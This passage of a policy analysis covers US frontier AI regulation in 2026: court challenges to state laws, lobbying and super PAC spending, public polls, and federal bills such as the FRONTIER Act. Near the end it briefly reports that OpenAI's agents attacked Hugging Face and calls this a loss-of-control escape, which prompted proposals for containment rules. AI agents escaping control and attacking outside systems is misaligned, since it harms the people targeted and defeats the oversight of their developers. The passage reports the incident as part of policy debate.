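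The label comparison works less well for SB 53. A summary of training data mostly states facts, but a report on catastrophic risk requires a developer to make judgments about the future. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it made companies "opine on" harmful content. It has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute. Experts disagree at least as much about AI catastrophes. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risks (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). If the court treats AI risk reports like climate risk reports,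 it could rule against SB 53.

California would have a good answer to the objection that SB 53 makes companies repeat the state's opinion, because the law lets each developer write its own framework and reach its own conclusions. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a different law, on reports about social media moderation, but the judges suggested that a state could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. A safety framework that a company already follows is fairly similar to such a policy.

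The case also pushes states towards an odd defence of their laws, one based on market safety. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to tie disclosures to products and to information that helps users evaluate them, because judges are then more likely to treat the disclosures as commercial speech. But the best reason for a frontier law is to protect people who never bought the model, and a report about dangers inside a developer's laboratory may be of little use to a shopper. A state's strongest public-safety provisions could therefore be the hardest to defend as consumer information. If a court struck them down on that ground, its ruling would limit what the state may force a company to publish without reducing the danger to the public.

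No court appears to have ruled yet on whether SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois act is constitutional. A Ninth Circuit decision on AB 2013 would guide any judge in California who heard a challenge to SB 53. It would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits, so courts could uphold a law in one state and strike down a nearly identical one in another until the Supreme Court settled the question.

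## Who uses each framing and how the public responds

Until the courts rule on the frontier laws, their future depends largely on legislators and the voters who elect them. Many of the people lobbying them don't fit the division between companies that want fewer rules and critics who want more. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the main political group opposing state AI laws. OpenAI itself endorsed Illinois's frontier law during the same election cycle. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a strict California bill, in 2024, and his company xAI has since sued three states over their AI laws.

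### What people told the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan, which President Trump had ordered as part of an effort to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. It received 10,068 comments. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), examines 45 of them in depth. Large technology companies wrote 16 of the 45, and smaller ones wrote five. The rest came from four venture capital groups, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

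The technology companies and their investors mostly wanted voluntary standards, investment in infrastructure and a federal law that would override state rules. The advocacy groups wanted bias audits, public oversight and redress for people harmed by AI, and they were more willing to let states experiment. Companies generally treated safety as a technical property that engineers could test and standardise, while advocates asked who would be safe and who would decide.

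Neither group said much about catastrophes. Carvão and colleagues found that Anthropic was the notable exception among the companies, as it wanted the government to require tests for national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. The other companies disagreed about how much oversight to accept. Microsoft and IBM presented public trust as a condition for selling AI, whereas OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put more weight on speed. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and one, True Ventures, called state impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".

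Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the full set of comments by type of author and by outlook. The researchers discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", which is 97% of the remainder. But "civil society" here includes private individuals, trade associations, companies such as JPMorgan Chase, and the International Center for Law & Economics, the source of the business-led case's warning about the "California Effect". The counts therefore can't be used to measure how far business differs from its critics.

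The labels for outlook should also be treated with caution. In a trial, Gemini and a second model agreed on them about 85% of the time, but both could be wrong. The researchers had also told Gemini to label comments that stressed American leadership as the work of "national security hawks". Since the White House had asked about American leadership, many people had reason to mention it regardless of their views on risk. The comments came only from people who chose to write, so they can't be the "representative snapshot" of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. The close reading of 45 comments is better evidence, at least of what leading companies wanted from the government in early 2025.

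### The fight over SB 1047

People used both framings to argue about California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wiener and the bill's sponsors, who included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, argued that developers had already promised to test for such dangers, but that the public should not have to depend on promises a company could drop when they became inconvenient.

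Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 to oppose the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, quotes their worry about "the innovation economy of California". They also thought that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected harms AI was already causing, and that the standards developers would need to follow did not yet exist.

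AI Now Institute describes the same bill as "baseline documentation and review requirements" for a narrow class of models. That makes it sound milder than it was, since it would also have banned the release of dangerous models. But the bill would have covered very few companies, which readers of the Lofgren letter could easily have missed.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. AI Now Institute attributes the veto to "immense pressure", but the reasons he gave in his veto message were largely about safety. He wrote that rules for only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also mentioned the danger of holding back useful innovation, and agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before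 acting.

Some of these disagreements were about facts. Researchers can test whether small models are as dangerous as large ones, and whether evaluations of biological risk are reliable enough to put into law. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody can directly observe whether it would have driven developers out of California. Wiener argued that moving would not help them, because the bill applied to any covered developer doing business in the state.

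Other disagreements would have remained even with perfect information. Suppose everyone accepted that the bill would cost $100 million a year in lost innovation and cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is $50 million a year, so someone who simply compares the two sums would oppose the bill, but someone who thinks society should pay extra to avoid mass death could reasonably support it. Lofgren preferred to deal first with harms that had already happened, partly because of a value judgment of this kind and partly because she doubted the evidence for catastrophic risk.

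A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a size threshold but imposes lighter duties. This suggests he objected more to the duties in SB 1047 than to its exclusion of small models, although he may also have changed his mind after the expert group he appointed recommended transparency rules.

### Who gains from each argument

Critics of the business-led case say it protects profits. AI Now Institute notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that he was lobbying against a safety measure fifteen months later. OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules instead of state ones. That position is consistent with calling regulation essential, although the change looks bad.

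A better test of companies' motives is whether they keep to their own argument when it becomes expensive. The business-led case relies on lawsuits to punish careless developers. Yet True Ventures told the White House that it opposed "onerous liability regimes" that made developers pay for downstream harm, and it proposed a law to limit liability. True Ventures may sincerely believe that lawsuits would ruin startups, but its proposal, like the Chamber's request for proof of intent, would weaken the legal pressure that the business-led case depends on. Internal budgets would be stronger evidence of self-interest if, for example, a company told legislators that a law would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars while its finance department expected to spend $2 million.

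The opposite charge is that safety rules entrench large AI laboratories by imposing costs that small rivals can't afford. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The revenue threshold in the state frontier laws makes this charge hard to defend, because small developers are exempt from the heaviest duties. The charge would be more convincing if small developers abandoned frontier AI because of SB 53, or if the large laboratories lobbied to lower the threshold.

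Safety rules could more plausibly help one large laboratory against another. Anthropic already publishes long safety reports, so a law requiring detailed reports would be less of a burden to it than to xAI. On export controls, Anthropic and Meta each took a view of national security that suited its business. Anthropic asked the White House to restrict exports of certain model weights, the files needed to run a model. It doesn't let customers download its own weights, so the restrictions would have affected its competitors more. Meta, which gave weights away at the time, said such controls would weaken the United States and help China.

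AI Now Institute, which is much more favourable to regulation, makes a different capture argument. It says that most AI safety work has been voluntary and led by industry, with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helping government institutes to set standards. It also criticises SB 813, a 2025 California bill that, by its account, would have let developers certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in court. Such a rule could protect developers from claims by people they harm. The annual audits in Illinois provide no such defence.

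Anthropic could profit from a transparency law that also protects the public, and a16z could profit from defeating a law that does nothing, so their motives don't show whether a law protects the public. The flaw in CCIA's $600 billion estimate would be just as serious if a university had published it. A financial interest is still a good reason to check an argument, especially when it relies on figures that only the company can see.

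### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides spent heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each.

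Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

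AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to one tracker. Gage uses another tracker, which had recorded $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, or about 61%. These totals exclude state elections, where both sides were also spending (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

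The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

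Bores finished second, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted despite spending much less than Public First. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. The campaign may also have been meant to make other legislators more cautious. Sledge describes a strategy, borrowed from a cryptocurrency super PAC, of building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who favour regulation. It did not deter Governor Pritzker, who signed the Illinois frontier law the following month, but legislators who decided against sponsoring a bill would leave no record.

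Leading the Future had less success in November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who won a race that Sataua counts among the most competitive. Gage therefore slightly overstates the network's losses in saying that it lost every competitive race it entered in the general election.

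Party explains these results better than AI policy does. In the general-election races that Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, the two networks' candidates did as follows:

| Network | Democrats won | Democrats lost | Republicans won | Republicans lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Public First | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The only Republican winner was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose main opponent was an independent. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of the winning Democrats backed by Public First. Public First spent $857,426 supporting Moskowitz's Republican opponent, more than three times what Leading the Future spent supporting Moskowitz, but Moskowitz, the candidate backed by opponents of regulation, won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and most of these races would probably have had the same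 result without any AI money.

The same caution applies to two groups that Gage calls AI populists. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance oppose politicians they consider too close to the AI industry. All ten candidates they opposed lost, or 11 out of 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans. These groups also only partly fit the safety-led camp. They worry mainly about who controls AI, and Guardrails Alliance takes money from both teachers' unions and people who work in the AI industry.

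White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Her figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how AI money did alone. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is looking ahead to 2028.

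### What voters want from government

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, note that more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres, and someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion about safety frameworks. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

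In a national poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of respondents said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The same poll asked how important various goals should be for the US government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow (2026) also emphasises this result in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Only about half gave promoting innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very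 concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These results favor the safety-led case, but they don't show support for any particular law. People rated each goal separately, so nobody had to say how much innovation they would give up for more control. Most adults also rated economic growth as highly important, and someone who believes that regulation slows growth would have to choose between growth and control. Many people worry most about job loss, which the frontier laws don't address. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that this was his biggest concern, and he imagined self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night.

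The AP-NORC questions about priorities also concern the US government, so they can't show whether people would rather have Congress or their own state write the rules. Answers to that question depend heavily on wording. Asking whether Congress should "stop states from protecting residents from AI" invites a no, while asking whether companies should face "one clear national standard instead of fifty" invites a yes, and many people could honestly give both answers. A fairer question would include what the federal rule requires, since people may accept a strong federal law in place of state laws but object to having no law at all.

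### Whether the framing changes opinions

No published experiment seems to have tested how the business-led and safety-led framings affect support for a state frontier AI law. The closest evidence comes from *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), for which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present harms such as bias.

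That result counts against part of AI Now Institute's argument that talk of existential risk has often drawn attention away from present harms. But AI Now is mostly concerned with what governments do, and legislatures have limited time even if the public can worry about both. Another limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and people can become more worried about AI without wanting a state to regulate it.

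Researchers could test the framings directly by describing SB 53 to four randomly chosen groups. One group would read that the law makes large developers plan for catastrophes, another would read that it adds paperwork and raises costs, a third would read both arguments, and a fourth would read neither. The group that reads both would be the most informative, because voters in a real campaign usually hear from both sides. The study would also have to be large, because even with 1,000 people in each group and support near 50%, a difference between two groups of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

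## How each framing shapes federal and state policy

Two legislators who agree that AI developers should publish safety frameworks can still write very different laws. They must also decide whether states may go further than Congress, whether the law acts before or after harm, who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous, which developers the law covers, and which agency enforces it. The business-led and safety-led framings usually favour different answers, although most federal proposals of 2026 combine the two.

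### Choices in designing an AI law

People who judge AI rules mainly by their cost want Congress to set a ceiling, because a floor lets every state add requirements for products sold nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would set a ceiling for rules on catastrophic risk. People who put safety first prefer a floor, because Congress might pass a weak law and take years to improve it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer chose a floor for their planned SAFE AI Act. Maloy, a Republican, wants Utah and other states to be able to "set safeguards of their own", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

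If markets and courts already punish careless developers, the law can wait until a product injures someone and then make the developer pay. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws reflected this view, since it would have removed most rules written for AI and left general law in force. Safety-led advocates reply that no payment makes up for a large enough disaster, so the FRONTIER Act requires frameworks, audits and reports in advance. Some on the safety-led side also support liability. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

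The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for a new model. If the government must prove danger, the model stays on sale while officials gather evidence, but if the developer must prove safety, the model stays off the market. The business-led framing favours putting the burden on the government because delay is expensive. The safety-led framing favours putting it on the developer, who holds the test results, because some mistakes are irreversible. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to justify any emergency order against a model. Bullock reports that some Trump administration officials considered the opposite approach in 2026, mandatory licensing before release, similar to the system for new drugs.

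Both framings favour light duties for small companies, but they differ on how to treat a small company that builds a dangerous model. The state frontier laws use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, while the federal FRONTIER Act also looks at spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. A startup that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on its models would avoid the heaviest duties under the state laws but count as large under the federal bill. An established company that earned $2 billion and spent $300 million on its only frontier model would be in the reverse position. Spending seems the better guide to danger, because it pays for the computing power that makes a model capable. The bill lets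 officials raise the thresholds as the technology changes, but apparently not lower them, which favours industry.

The business-led framing favours existing bodies and voluntary standards over a new regulator, which would have reason to keep adding rules. The safety-led framing calls for an agency that can write binding rules and hire people who understand the technology. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have given regulatory powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has none now. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the center, nearly seven times its current $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

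State legislators face the same choices, except the one about ceilings. Texas bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, a rule that places very little burden on honest developers. In 2026, Virginia legislators considered licensing independent verifiers of AI safety but settled for a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The campaign against state laws

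The moratorium was the purest business-led proposal to come close to passing. The House approved it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models and automated decision systems, but let them keep laws that made AI easier to develop or use. Bullock notes that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Leaving that gap makes sense if state rules are the problem and markets already provide safety.

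Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, then voted 99 to 1 in July to strike it from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because senators who had wanted a shorter version also voted to remove it. But the vote showed that supporters could not get preemption through the Senate without offering something in return.

Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn to pass it through the annual defence bill. In a letter of 26 November published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), members of Congress opposed both that attempt and a planned executive order on the same subject. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill, and President Trump signed the order on 11 December.

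The executive order cannot repeal state AI laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also gave the attorney general 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force. The department met that deadline in January but does not appear to have challenged any of the three frontier laws.

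Eight days after the order, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed writing it into federal law. Her plan would create one national rulebook and add protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", which she contrasted with "AI amnesty", according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). So even a senator who shared the president's complaint about the patchwork of state laws thought Congress should add its own protections when it displaced those laws.

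The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws while preserving general laws that protect children, and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator. This was more of a compromise than the moratorium, but the White House still opposed state regulation of frontier AI development.

### How Mythos changed the White House's position

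According to Bullock, until April 2026 administration officials mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and dealt with state safety laws mainly by trying to preempt them. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability led them to change their statements and then their actions.

In early June the White House issued an order on testing AI models before release. Developers of certain frontier models could share them with the government, and a programme led by the National Security Agency would evaluate how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. The order fitted the business-led framing because participation was voluntary, so a company could decline and still release its model.

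The administration's next step didn't fit it at all. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid the company from giving foreign nationals access. Bullock explains that in practice the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. A company that offers a model to anyone with an account would presumably struggle to check every user's nationality.

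After spending more than a year fighting state AI laws, the White House imposed a restriction harsher than anything in them. None of the three frontier laws lets an official take a model off the market. The developer also had fewer protections than under those laws. Bullock says the government seems to have been caught by surprise and to have relied on legally questionable powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for Anthropic. He doesn't take a position on whether the decision was wise, because that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was.

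The restriction kept Anthropic out of the market only briefly. On 9 November, the company released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, for general use with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Congress had still not written a procedure for future cases like this one.

Both framings give reasons to want legislation. A developer needs to know what might block a product launch and how to appeal. The public needs officials who can act quickly on a real danger and have the staff to recognise one. Bullock concludes that without legislation, security agencies will keep handling the risks of frontier AI case by case.

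### Two disputed words in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, just before the Fable decision. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would set national rules for large frontier developers, modelled on the state frontier laws, and in exchange would for three years bar states from regulating AI development.

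The federal rules would have gone further than the state ones. Large developers would have needed a licensed outside verifier within a year and a new assessment every six months. The verifier would have judged both whether the developer had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate. Commerce could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would have dealt with cursory documents like xAI's. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day of a violation, so a framework missing for 90 days could have cost a developer $90 million.

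But the ceiling would also have loosened some state requirements. The draft would have replaced the 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois with California's 15 days, and it left out the ownership filings those two states require.

The main dispute was over which state laws the draft would displace. The draft would displace any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. "Development" meant what a developer did before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. The draft preserved general laws and laws on activities after deployment.

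Trahan's office said the draft would turn the three frontier laws into federal standards and would also preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of its SB 942, on watermarking. DLA Piper likewise reads the clause fairly narrowly in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The firm expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive, but thinks the three frontier laws might not.

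Bullock thinks a court would read the words more broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so judges would have to compare it with similar phrases. He places it between "relating to", which displaces almost any state law connected with a subject, and "expressly regulates", which displaces only laws that regulate the subject on their face. For comparable language, courts have tended to consider what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations, a power federal law reserved for Congress.

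Suppose a state bans companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law appears to regulate an activity after deployment, so the draft would seem to preserve it. A company that could comply by adding a filter to the finished product would have little ground to object. But if it could comply only by retraining the model, it could argue that the ban regulates development. For this reason, Bullock thinks it is uncertain whether many state laws on chatbots and children, including Idaho's, would survive. He considers it almost certain that the draft would displace Colorado's replacement AI act and parts of the Texas law.

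His reading seems more plausible than the narrow one, at least for laws that companies can obey only by changing a model. The draft defined development broadly, and the Supreme Court has refused to let a state avoid preemption by regulating sales. The exemption for activities after deployment would still leave some state laws in force. Either way, the uncertainty was a flaw in a bill meant to reduce legal confusion. The sponsors could have avoided it by naming the state laws they wanted to replace.

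Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not yet passed. If the draft had become law in 2026, it would have blocked new state rules on AI development until 2029, while models became more capable. States could then have regulated again alongside the federal system, so the relief for companies would have been temporary. Trahan's office presented the expiry date as a way to keep Congress engaged.

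Bullock still wanted Congress to pass a version with narrower preemption. He argues that AI may create serious national security problems within ten years, perhaps within two, and that only the federal government could handle them. An agency needs years to acquire the necessary staff and experience, so it should start before anyone knows exactly which rules it will need. This answers AEI's argument for waiting well, because a government without experts has fewer options when the danger arrives. But Bullock concedes that Commerce might do the job badly, as its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

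He also found two gaps in the safety provisions. The draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It was also unclear whether a developer had to improve precautions that a verifier found inadequate.

Bullock called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

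### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more members from each party. It dropped the phrase "specifically regulating" and would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the bill targets. State laws on the use of AI and on protecting minors would remain in force. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and to enforce the federal rules.

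Obernolte used both framings to defend the bill. He said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance. The bill combines the two most closely in its standard for acceptable risk, which none of the state laws has. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to keep a licensed verifier to assess whether they had done enough to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

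This test could permit a good deal of carelessness, though it sounds like a sensible compromise between innovation and safety. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution cuts the expected harm of a $500 billion disaster from $5 billion to $1 billion. If the model's benefits were worth $20 billion, they would outweigh the risk even without the precaution, so the developer could pass the test without spending the money. A stricter standard would require every precaution that prevents more expected harm than it costs. Officials might be able to close this gap, since the bill lets them write minimum requirements for frameworks. They would also have to decide who estimates the benefits, because a developer has a strong incentive to overestimate them.

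The emergency powers look like a response to the Fable decision. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for one violation lasting 90 days, which is enough to influence even a very large developer.

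No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give Anthropic and its competitors much better protection than they had in June. But it might not prevent another decision like the one on Fable, because an administration could still use export controls and give a different reason.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said when it was introduced that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill appears to treat loss of control as reportable even if nobody is hurt, so unlike California's law, it would probably have covered the attack. But reporting an escape does not prevent one. Another co-sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing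 models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Some safety advocates who had criticised the June draft welcomed the new bill. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called it "undoubtedly a step in the right direction" but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers, and agencies often miss deadlines. If preemption began when the president signed the bill, developers could operate for six months or longer without the state rules or important federal ones.

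### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that went further: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

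A duty of care concerns the product itself, so a developer that published an honest but poor safety framework would satisfy California's transparency law but could still breach this duty. Republicans were therefore discussing stronger safety rules than any state had passed, in exchange for the preemption that business wanted. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

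Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill went from promising to stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 16 September, the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The next month, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat published her own framework on catastrophic risk.

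Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

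The difference over courts could matter a great deal in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would apparently stay in use until the government persuaded a judge. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second arrangement because it had just lost a product to a sudden order, but the Fable decision gave everyone else a reason to want a check on hasty officials too. Still, a judge would have to act very fast if the model were already helping attackers.

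| Proposal | State laws | Outside checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Three-year ban on laws "specifically regulating" development | Licensed verifiers | Injunctions for violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Ceiling on three kinds of catastrophic-risk rule | Annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Temporary orders that the secretary must justify |
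| Senate draft (September) | Overrides state AI laws | Negotiators disagreed | Government may block; company may sue |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Overrides some state laws | Unlicensed evaluators | Government must first persuade a court |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Floor | Outside review | Emergency orders for serious, immediate danger |

### The November revisions and the next Congress

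On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Most importantly, the new version would preserve stricter state laws. The federal rules would become a floor instead of a ceiling, so states could again add to them.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, set civil penalties and give the government targeted emergency powers. Beyer said the three were still seeking expert advice on the text, so the outline is a statement of intent. The act's effect will depend largely on details such as who may issue an emergency order and what they must prove.

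Business has less reason to support either proposal than it had to support the July bill. If Congress sets a floor, a developer has to comply with federal rules and might also have to satisfy several states. The extra burden could be small, as it is with the three similar state laws, but companies would lose the guarantee of uniform rules that was their main reason to accept federal regulation. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to preemption, so he may not want to sponsor a bill without it.

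None of these proposals has become law. The House referred the July bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Science Committee had already approved a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire.

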